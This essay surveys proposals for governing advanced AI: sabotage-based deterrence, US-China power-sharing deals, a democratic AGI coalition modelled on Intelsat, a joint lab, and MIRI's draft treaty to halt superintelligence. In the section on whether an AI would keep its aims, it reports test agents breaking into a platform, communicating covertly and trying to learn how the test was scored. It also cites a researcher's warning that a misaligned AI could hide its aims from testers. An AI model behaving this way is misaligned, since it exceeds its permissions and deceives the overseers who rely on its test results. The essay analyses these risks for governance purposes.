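The United States and China may already have a crude way to stop each other from pulling far ahead in AI, which is to threaten sabotage. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks, and they suggest ways to make it stable.

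*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to tampering with models and, in extreme cases, to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. For the situation to be stable, each side would have to know enough about the other's projects and be able to disrupt them. If the threat of sabotage worked, both sides would avoid provocative projects, so neither would carry it out.

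The threat of sabotage could support a power-sharing deal. To break the deal, a country would need a lead large enough to protect its AI projects from attack, which is more than it would need if its rival could only protest. The weaker country could also offer not to attack as part of the negotiations. But deterrence alone doesn't give anyone a share of AGI's benefits.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that deterrence deserves further study but would probably only delay AGI. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers build dangerous systems without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. AI might also become so good at fixing software flaws that cyberattacks stopped working. A government would then have to threaten missile strikes, and might hit an ordinary data centre that it had mistaken for the site of a superintelligence project.

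Deterrence also depends on what the other side believes. A government that doesn't think superintelligence is dangerous may not understand why its rival would attack a data centre, and so may not take the threat seriously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that countries under constant threat might train AI to fight and outmanoeuvre their rivals, which could make the AI more likely to seek power for itself. They don't reach a firm view on whether this risk outweighs the benefit of a delay, which would give researchers more time to make AI safe.

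### Whether the deal would come too early

Even a deal that both countries would keep might be a mistake. Governments would be deciding the long-term future before they knew what it would contain or had thought carefully about what they valued, so the deal could cause lock-in.

Moorhouse distinguishes two kinds of regret. People who insure a house that never burns down lose money, but their decision was reasonable. Giving something up without understanding what it is worth is a bad decision even given the odds. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave all citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became enormously rich. A government might similarly give up most of its claim to space because it couldn't imagine a use for other stars.

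He proposes several safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. Only people who could show that they understood a deal would be allowed to make it. Society could cap the share of their future resources that people may trade away, perhaps at 10%, or restrict how they use what they gain, for example by banning weapons. The parties could also agree to let a future AI system cancel the deal if it concludes that they misjudged the terms.

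A cap seems easiest to apply to countries. They could agree to divide only some future resources and leave the rest for later generations, although that would also leave more to fight over. A cancellation clause is riskier because it could weaken the commitment. The winner would have a strong reason to claim that the original deal was a mistake, and if it had built the AI that judged the claim, the loser would have little reason to trust the verdict.

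Readers of Moorhouse's summary on the EA Forum, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), proposed alternatives. Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties might agree only on general principles and trust wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. This defines a good future by procedure and reduces the risk of locking in a foolish division of resources, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever interprets the principles. Another reader worried that two powers that each controlled half of space might threaten or fight each other, and preferred a single AI that both had helped to design.

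Moorhouse prefers two powers to one because a single ruler could impose bad values on everyone and leave no other society to escape to. This is a reason to share power, but not to limit it to two countries.

### Countries outside the deal

It isn't obvious that this deal fits Moorhouse's general case for voluntary deals, which is that the parties expect to gain and nobody else loses. In the even split, the United States and China divide all 10,000 units and leave nothing for the rest of the world. Other countries might do no better if one power won outright, but they would do much better if nobody gained a decisive advantage.

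At even odds, each power would accept any share over 100 units, so the two could keep 1,000 each, leave 8,000 to everyone else and still both prefer the deal to a race. But they would have a selfish reason to be this generous only if other countries could withhold something the two powers needed or threaten something they valued.

Countries that supply equipment for making advanced chips have this kind of leverage today. Their leverage depends on how easily a buyer can replace them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between people and AI. In this model, if AI can get an essential input from any of several identical groups, competition leaves each group with only what it would have if bargaining failed. A group that controls the input alone, or several groups that bargain together, can demand more.

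This creates a problem for one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals. They want data centres and essential parts of the chip industry spread across democratic countries, to make it harder for one group or government to seize too much power. But if ten countries had similar data centres, an AI company could threaten to leave any one of them. The ten would have more leverage if they agreed on common terms.

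Suppliers also have leverage only until their customers learn to do without them, and AI may shorten that time. A promise of future payments would be poor compensation for their help, because the AI powers could stop paying once they had their own factories. Computing power on the suppliers' own territory, or copies of advanced models that they could run themselves, would be harder to take back.

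Smaller nuclear powers such as France and India could still threaten to retaliate against an attack. The threat might protect their independence without winning them a share of AI's benefits, and it would protect them less if AI could find and destroy their weapons. Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor an essential part of the chip supply chain. Their best hope may be to join a coalition with countries that have one or the other.

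### Citizens once AI no longer needs their work

Governments have long needed their people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gives ordinary citizens some leverage over their rulers. Mohseni's model helps explain how AI could weaken it. The model is mainly about AI with its own goals, but if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it. Assume that this party doesn't care about other people at all. A bargain that leaves people better off than before AI is then possible only if

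share of resources people need < 1 − AI's independence + cost people can impose

The share people need is the one that would make them as well off as they were before AI. AI's independence is the fraction of its output it could produce without people. The loss people can inflict, for example by sabotage or revolt, is also a fraction of AI's output.

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in people's hands. In the model, people then need 20% of all resources to be as well off as before. Suppose also that AI could produce 70% of its output without people, and that people could destroy 5% of it. Their leverage is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, which is more than 0.20, so a good bargain is possible. If AI could produce 90% of its output alone, their leverage would fall to 0.15 and no such bargain would be possible.

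People with enough leverage to bargain may still get a bad deal, because a very strong opponent may give them only slightly more than they would have if bargaining failed. That could be less than they had before AI. For example, AI companies might outbid them for land and energy without attacking anyone.

Most workers are easy to replace, so one who threatens to stop working has little leverage. A large group that stopped work at the same time would have more, but only while the work still required people. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell steeply after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Unlike horses, people can vote, but a vote protects citizens only if those who control the police and the army respect the result.

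Economic growth alone doesn't solve the problem. If AI makes society much richer, keeping everyone comfortable takes a smaller share of its resources, so a ruler who cares a little about the public may do it. A ruler who doesn't care at all still has no reason to give up even 1% of those resources.

Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable and that people become less able to impose costs on it. The model doesn't prove either assumption. New kinds of work that only people can do might keep appearing, and many rulers do care about their citizens. The numbers in the example are only illustrations, so we can't use them to predict when people would lose their leverage.

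In the model, people do have a reason to ask for guarantees while they can still halt AI development. If they expect a bad bargain later, they may halt it even when everyone could gain from continuing. A promise that AI's controllers couldn't break would avoid this loss. If people wait until AI no longer depends on them, they will have to negotiate the guarantee from the weak position it was supposed to protect them from.

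MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument about politics within the United States. Almost all Americans might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government, because hardly anyone expects to belong to such a group. As it becomes clearer who might gain that power, those people will have more reason to resist limits on it. A country has courts and police to enforce such limits, while the United States and China have no equivalent to enforce a deal between them. But domestic limits also depend partly on officials and soldiers refusing illegal orders, and AI that replaced them might obey those orders.

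## Proposals to build AGI jointly

A promise to share power is hard to enforce because whoever builds AGI first could break it. Some researchers suggest that governments avoid this problem by building and owning AGI together. The governments would write their agreed aims into the system, so no country would have to trust a stronger rival to carry them out later. Each would still have to trust that its partners couldn't seize the system and that the AI would pursue those aims.

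### A project led by democracies

William MacAskill sets out a detailed plan for a coalition of democracies to build AGI, and then superintelligence, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Together they have about 9% of the world's people. MacAskill calls this unjust to everyone else but doubts that the United States would accept much less influence. Other countries and large companies could buy shares later. He would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he presumes the United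 States would reject that. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founders, despite its chip factories, to make Chinese membership more likely.

Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, anyone training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations would need the project's approval and would have to show that the model couldn't meaningfully automate AI research. Countries that stayed outside but respected the limit would get access to the project's models, some of its profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude countries that neither joined nor respected the limit from AI-related trade.

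Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that respected the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as the AI's basic aims and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

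These rules may protect the smaller founders less than MacAskill intends. Companies would get no votes for their shares, and he doesn't explain what would happen to the votes attached to the shares they buy. If those votes disappeared and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is a two-thirds majority by itself. The rules would still require five other founders to agree, but the draft treaty omits that requirement. Enforcing the agreement is also a major decision, so the other founders could never outvote the United States to punish it for a violation.

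They would have to rely on physical controls instead. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, so that unlocking them would require at least six founders.

MacAskill suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, which can split a secret number among three people so that any two can recover it. Each person gets a different point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number. Two points determine the line, and so the number, but one point is compatible with any number. A more complicated curve can split the number among nine founders so that any six, but no fewer, can recover it.

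Splitting the key among the founders protects a stored model better than one in use, because the project must decrypt the weights to run the model. If American soldiers took over a data centre while the AI was running, the other founders' pieces of the key might not matter. Kill switches are meant to deal with that, but MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept them, in a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He mentions a milder arrangement in which each founder could destroy only its own share of the chips, which would leave the United States with whatever chips it owned.

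### Whether the alternatives are worse

MacAskill compares his project with three other ways to develop AGI:

| Alternative | Advantages of the coalition | Disadvantages of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | Limits any one country's power, is more legitimate and is likelier to share benefits; may have a larger lead, which would leave time to pause | More bureaucracy, and more people who could leak secrets |
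| Private companies under regulation | Less racing and probably better security | More concentrated power and perhaps less innovation |
| A project led by the UN | Easier to achieve, with fewer concessions to authoritarian governments and less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or war |

He tentatively prefers the coalition, but he calls the plan unfinished, doesn't expect to continue working on it, and says its details are almost certainly wrong. He worries that such an unusual organisation would make bad decisions or concentrate too much power. He has become more hesitant since first writing the plan, partly because he now thinks AI may improve itself less explosively than he expected. If so, competitors would have more time to catch up and a monopoly would be less useful. He also now thinks companies are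 more likely to solve alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend) for ordinary commercial reasons.

The project would probably make AGI arrive sooner. On current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and MacAskill wants the project to pay for runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. He would accept AGI arriving sooner in exchange for a lead big enough to let the project stop at dangerous moments, even for a few months. But pausing training isn't on his list of major decisions, so the United States would apparently decide whether to do it.

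### How Intelsat shared control

MacAskill models his proposal on Intelsat, an organisation that governments founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The preamble to its founding treaty, published by the UK Foreign Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), cites a UN principle that all nations should have access to satellite communications.

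Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Intelsat's first members based votes on each country's expected use of the satellite system, measured mostly by international telephone traffic. The United States started with about 60% of the votes, and the rules prevented its share from falling below 50.5% as more countries joined. Comsat, a private company that Congress set up, represented the United States and managed the satellites.

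Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members couldn't agree within 60 days on certain matters, including budgets and launches, the additional share required fell to 8.5%, and the Europeans could no longer block a decision that the United States and those three countries supported. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

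The United States had the technology and money to build the system alone. European governments considered threatening to set up a rival but realised they couldn't. President Kennedy's administration nevertheless chose a joint project before consulting them. It wanted a quick victory in the space race and a system that would spread American influence in developing countries. Without the joint project, AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, would probably have built a network mainly for rich countries. The United States also needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory and reserve radio frequencies.

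The United States shared control because it wanted something that required willing partners. A government that mainly wanted AGI for military dominance would have less reason to share it. The allies have more leverage this time because of their role in the chip supply chain. MacAskill suggests that they form a coalition before approaching the United States. They could then threaten to withhold equipment, sell it to China or start their own project. These threats would be much more believable if governments thought AGI was close and feared that they would otherwise lose all power.

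American control of Intelsat didn't last. To get a quick agreement in 1964, the United States had promised to renegotiate the terms later. Abbott Washburn, who took part in the renegotiation, told the COMSAT History Project that Intelsat had until then been "very much a creature of the United States". The new terms took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, began to move management from Comsat to Intelsat itself, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. By 1996 Comsat's investment share was 19%, still the largest, according to GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

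MacAskill copies this approach by proposing a temporary treaty, with final terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. But in 1964 the parties expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could expect a stronger bargaining position when they renegotiated. If AGI gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, the allies would be renegotiating when their position was weakest.

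Intelsat's members also had a protection that the joint owners of an AGI would lack. If the United States had seized the satellites, other countries could have refused to connect their ground stations, leaving the network of little use for international calls. An AGI would remain useful to whoever seized it. Intelsat is weak evidence about cooperation between rivals, because the Soviet Union stayed out. The Soviet Union's own network, Intersputnik, remained small, but a Chinese AI project is less likely to do so.

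### A joint laboratory for rivals

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China merge two of their best AI companies. They imagine combining OpenAI and DeepSeek into "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investments into the merged company and recruit the best researchers from each country.

They reject disarmament because AI has many peaceful uses. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines and wealth it might produce. A country would lose little by sharing AI, because models are easy to copy. But if the two countries only promised to give each other their best models, either might keep a better one secret. If the joint laboratory stayed ahead of every other developer, each country would know that it had the best AI available.

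The laboratory would train one basic model and then adapt it separately to each country's politics and values, so the governments would not need to agree on what a good future is. They would also take roughly equal shares of the computing power for running the models, because the best AI is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies.

That last condition would require a large concession from the United States, which has about five times as much computing power as China in the largest AI supercomputers. If the same ratio held for the computing power used to run models, an equal division would require the United States to give up 40% of its own. China could build more data centres instead, but the United States would then have to let it catch up.

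The laboratory would also leave governments tempted to cheat. Its researchers would learn everything needed to start a secret project at home, and each government could use its copies of the joint AI to help. Goldstein and Salib's laboratory would have to stay ahead of such projects, which gets harder as AI takes over more of the research. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cooperation between the United States and China would produce the most economic growth, but that each would choose to sabotage the other in a game played only once. A joint laboratory would improve on this if working together let each side notice cheating early enough to respond.

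### A consensus superintelligence

Others want rivals to choose the AI's values together as well as share its technology. OscarD, the reader of Moorhouse's EA Forum post who preferred a single AI to two powers dividing space, suggested that the United States and China build one superintelligence aligned to "the good". In the simpler version, each country's values would have some weight in the AI's decisions, much as parties have seats in a parliament. In the more ambitious version, the countries would agree on a few moral principles or a process of moral reflection, train the AI on both Western and Chinese texts, and let it decide how to act.

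OscarD argues that a single, jointly built AI would avoid a wasteful race to settle space. It could also weigh both sides' values, find compromises more easily than two governments that distrust each other, and enforce the result. A deal to divide resources might need a jointly trusted AI to enforce it anyway, so building one wouldn't necessarily be an extra difficulty.

Each government might also expect an AI that reflected properly to favour its own political ideals. American officials may expect it to favour liberal democracy, and Chinese officials may expect it to favour socialism. OscarD thinks this disagreement makes a deal easier because each side can expect to get more than half of what it wants.

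But risk-averse governments might still prefer a guaranteed half. In Moorhouse's example, an even split gives each country 5,000 units. If a country instead had an 80% chance of the AI giving it all 10,000 units and a 20% chance of getting 1 unit, it would value that gamble the same as a guaranteed 1,585 units. If the AI gave 9,000 units to the side it agreed with and 1,000 to the other, the country would value the gamble at about 5,800 units and accept it. The governments would therefore have to agree beforehand on how well the AI must treat the side it disagrees with, which brings back part of the negotiation that the AI was supposed to replace.

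Michael Dickens replied that if the two countries can cooperate on superintelligence, they should first agree not to build it until there is broad consensus on how to do so safely, and that a global agreement on its aims could come afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects an immediate joint project, because alignment research is too immature. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that governments have a selfish reason to agree not to build superintelligence. If building it might cause a war, lead to a loss of control or upset a country's political system, both powers should prefer that nobody build it.

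Dickens seems right about the order. A joint project has to prevent secret projects too, so it needs most of the inspection a ban would need, and the parties must also agree on ownership, aims and control. The main counterargument is that a joint project would produce benefits that members could lose by cheating, whereas a ban requires countries to keep giving something up. That could make a joint project easier to maintain, but only if the AI were safe enough to deliver the benefits.

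### Who would write the aims

The project's governing board would probably have the final say over the AI's purpose, including when its written instructions were unclear. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI then improved very quickly, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other country. The AI's instructions would then be closer to a constitution for the world, even if members had thought they were approving instructions for a product.

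For this reason Forethought favours temporary terms and fixed votes. If votes followed population after AGI, a country might gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies to a body that represents everyone. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Forethought adds that expanding representation from one ruler to 100 million people multiplies it by 100 million, while expanding it from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten.

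That calculation counts people as if each added the same amount of moral diversity. The nine founders are mostly rich and have similar political systems, so the project may miss many views held by the billions of people it leaves out.

MacAskill's draft treaty lists both harms to avoid and goals to pursue. "Safe" AI must not help anyone develop new biological weapons, for example, and "beneficial" AI should protect individual rights and help people live longer, happier lives. The members would still have to decide what to do when these aims conflicted. Suppose the AI could prevent terrorist attacks by reading everybody's messages. If the treaty didn't settle whether it should, what the AI did would depend on how its developers had trained it. The project would hire private companies to train the AI, so their employees might make choices that governments noticed only later.

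### Whether an AI would keep them

Developers can't yet guarantee that an AI will keep the aims they give it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That August, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI had full control over their training and the test, yet the agents pursued a goal nobody had intended.

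A jointly owned AI could fail in the same way, and a much more capable one might hide the failure. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (80,000 Hours, 2026), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says that a misaligned AI might conceal its aims until it no longer needed to. The members would then get the test results they hoped for. He thinks a few months would not be enough to solve this problem, and even ten years probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. This is one researcher's view, but a treaty that relies on the AI to enforce it needs strong evidence that he is too pessimistic.

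### One project or several

Even an AI that obeyed perfectly would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good. Customers could no longer turn to a competitor, and fewer outside experts would be able to expose abuses. Somebody could more easily make the AI secretly loyal to one person. Rules against such abuses would help, but a powerful enough project might ignore them. A merger might also prompt China to speed up its work and try harder to steal the results.

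MacAskill replies that a coalition is safer than one country because each member fears losing power to the others. He adds that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical member of a coalition is less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. But this second argument works best when members have similar numbers of votes. With 52% of the votes, the United States would decide every ordinary question regardless of what the typical member wanted, so an American president with dictatorial ambitions could do a great deal before needing another member's consent.

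*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo's team, proposes that "multiple companies across multiple countries" develop AI slowly under an international deal, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that companies would publish how they trained their models and what values they put into them. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries could check what those companies were doing. If the deal collapsed, rivals could destroy data centres built since it began, so that nobody could use the extra computing power to race faster.

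This would make it harder for one government to take over, and outsiders could look for hidden loyalties. But many more developers would have to obey the rules, and publishing their methods would help anyone who wanted to break those rules. The team gives something like its plan a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15% even if it did.

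## The draft agreement to halt work on superintelligence

A joint AGI project would still produce AGI, and perhaps superintelligence soon afterwards. The most detailed plan for preventing that is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, released in November 2025 by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It includes a draft agreement in 15 articles, with commentary. A conference published a shorter version in July 2026.

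The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because no inspector could safely test a system for that ability, the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Under the chemical and biological weapons conventions, a peaceful purpose can make a dangerous substance legal, but a company that broke the draft's limits to cure cancer would still be in violation.

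Miotti (2023) had already proposed a similar ban in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. That treaty would have banned the use and even the possession of models above the limit, and it left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. The MIRI draft lets people keep the models they have and covers enforcement in much more detail.

### The limits on training

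Both drafts measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The MIRI draft has these rules:

| Calculations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Developers need no approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
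| More than 10²³ on further training of an existing model | Banned |

The ban would have covered some models that already existed. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set a low limit on computing because nobody knows how much would produce a dangerous model.

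Suppose someone trains a model on 16 H100s, a type of NVIDIA chip. Each can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at low precision, and a realistic training run uses about half of that capacity:

time to reach 10²² = 10²² ÷ (16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week

Reaching 10²⁴ would take 100 times as long, or about two years. This is why the draft lets people keep up to 16 unmonitored H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to keep larger clusters in facilities they declare to inspectors. But a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ in less than three hours if it worked as efficiently, so inspectors there would have very little time to react.

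### The limits on research

Like any fixed limit on computing, this one would weaken as methods improve. The draft cites an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, or 243 over five years.

The true rate may be much higher. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computing needed to match existing models may fall by a factor of 60 each year. A hundredfold reduction would then take little more than one year, compared with just over four years at a factor of three.

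For this reason the draft also restricts research. Members would ban or closely monitor work on more efficient training methods, on training across many scattered computers, and on better AI chips. They could not fund, publish or teach banned research, or let anyone else do so on their territory. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

Governments have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. But a physicist who understood the bomb still needed uranium or plutonium to build one. If someone found a way to train a dangerous AI on a few ordinary computers, the draft's controls on chips would no longer help much.

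### How inspectors would check

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. Companies could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would look for undeclared chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and tips from employees.

Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much power. One H100 chip uses about as much as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them needs as much as a town (Scher, 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*). According to the draft's commentary, intelligence agencies would probably find clusters of 10,000 chips and might or might not find clusters of 1,000, while clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

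New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Taiwan is not a UN member, but it already accepts nuclear inspectors through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and the drafters suggest something similar for chips.

Inspectors would then have to distinguish training a new model from running a finished one. When developers train a model on many groups of chips, each group processes different data, and the groups repeatedly exchange large updates. Groups that only run a finished model need to exchange much less. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between groups, which would make large training runs very inefficient. They could also ask the operator for a record of its work, repeat a small part of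 that work on other chips and check whether the results match. If no method worked well enough, the operator would have to turn the chips off.

The draft bans research on better methods of training over slow connections, partly because they would undermine the first of these checks. Chips that reported their own use would be more convenient, but the drafters think it would take two to five years to develop ones that a government couldn't secretly tamper with.

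Checking what people do with a finished model is harder still. In August 2025, the drafters thought existing AI was not obviously capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence very much. Models have improved a lot since then. If they can now do important parts of AI research, the draft's focus on training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask models to do.

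Scher called the research ban a weak point of an earlier version because compliance was so hard to verify. The current draft relies on interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside some organisations. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred may be essential. Governments could therefore keep track of many of the most important people, but they would be less likely to notice three unknown researchers with a good idea.

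### From sanctions to air strikes

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, but it could add others. A technical body would run the inspections. In an emergency, that body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

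A member country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The Council could then send inspectors to a suspected site, and the country would have to admit them within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

The Council makes all these decisions by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of a secret site on its own territory, or a finding that it had cheated. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no country such a veto. The MIRI draft partly makes up for this by keeping inspectors at declared data centres and letting both powers run their own intelligence operations. Those operations might uncover a secret data centre, but they couldn't force the other government to let inspectors in.

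The draft would allow "Protective Actions" as a last resort. A member with credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Except in urgent cases, it would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to explain its attack publicly, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the danger was over. It couldn't use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to treat the attack as aggression.

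The attacker wouldn't need the Council's permission. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but a country with a seat could veto any criticism of itself. Enforcement between the United States and China would therefore depend mainly on each government's ability to retaliate.

The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. The Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many international lawyers would deny that the right covers bombing a data centre because of what it might produce. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Members could promise not to complain when others attacked them, but countries outside the agreement would have made no such promise.

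The draft also tries to prevent a country from leaving the way North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still face Protective Actions after leaving. But a government that left because it wanted superintelligence would hardly give up its chips first. The rules might work against a small country, but probably no one could force the United States or China to comply.

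### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to any of this. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, followed by advance notice of large training runs. MIRI's *Summary* adds that a crisis or near miss could change governments' minds quickly. But waiting for one would make the agreement harder to enforce, because algorithms would improve and there would be more chips.

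The halt would also delay the medicines and wealth that more advanced AI might bring, and the United States would give up its lead in AI. The drafters reply that people could keep using existing AI, and that even a 10% risk of extinction is far more than governments accept from any other technology. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, so most put it lower.

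The benefit also depends on how far a halt would reduce the risk. If it cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 8%, governments would be weighing decades of delay against a reduction of two percentage points. That is a weaker reason to halt than the 10% figure suggests, but still a strong one, since 2% of the world's population is about 160 million people, even before counting future generations.

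A halt might slow down safety research. Researchers learn how AI systems go wrong partly by studying very capable ones, and many methods that make AI safer also make it more useful. Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously would therefore continue development slowly and use AI to help with safety research. The drafters call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because they expect early AGI to be either too weak to solve the problem quickly or too dangerous to trust. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI can be capable enough to do the hardest safety research while people can still control it. If it can, a low limit on training could prevent the research that the limit is meant to allow time for.

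Governments might also abuse their new powers. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) makes this criticism of an earlier paper by three of the drafters, which proposed tracking chips and building in ways to switch them off. It warns that the "cure may be worse than the disease". The drafters reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence, which would threaten freedom far more than chip inspections. They also suggest defining the new powers narrowly and making their use transparent.

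Their reply is convincing if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If superintelligence is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it prevents. The safeguards would also depend on governments that may not want them. For instance, the draft requires members to protect people who report secret AI projects. An engineer at a Chinese military laboratory would have to trust the government to protect someone who had told foreigners one of its secrets.

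### Holdouts and the risk of war

The drafters estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Countries that didn't halt could also attract researchers who wanted to continue their work, and their companies could undercut competitors that had to obey the rules.

MIRI replies that holdouts could not get enough chips. A coalition that included the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands would control nearly all production of advanced chips, and outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also get access to shared computing power, while outsiders would face trade restrictions. This answer seems strong for the first few years. MIRI concedes that better algorithms could eventually make up for a shortage of chips, though it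 expects this would take many years for a country with little computing power.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as good examples of how the world can deal with holdouts, but North Korea got its bomb anyway and inspectors have lost track of Iran's most dangerous uranium. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can be a success even though nine countries have nuclear weapons, but if the drafters are right about superintelligence, an agreement to prevent it fails completely the first time anyone builds it.

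To prevent that, members would have to be willing to attack, which could start a war. A threat to bomb a small country's data centre might be believable, but a strike on an American or Chinese one could lead to nuclear war, whatever both governments had promised about retaliation. The drafters argue that governments afraid of superintelligence might attack even without an agreement, so it is better to state in advance what would provoke them and offer peaceful ways to settle disputes. Inspections could also show a suspicious government that its rival was not cheating.

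The agreement would probably make war between the United States and China less likely as long as both wanted it to work, but it might raise the risk for other countries. The two strongest powers could agree to let each other bomb a country whose government doubted the danger of superintelligence and never joined.

### When a halt should end

The draft agreement has no end date, and none of its 15 articles sets a condition for lifting the limits. The commentary suggests several conditions, including years of success in solving alignment problems, broad agreement among experts that the methods would work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. A public statement from late 2025, which the published version cites, called for scientific consensus and "strong public buy-in". Miotti proposed letting an international agency lift the ban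 once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely.

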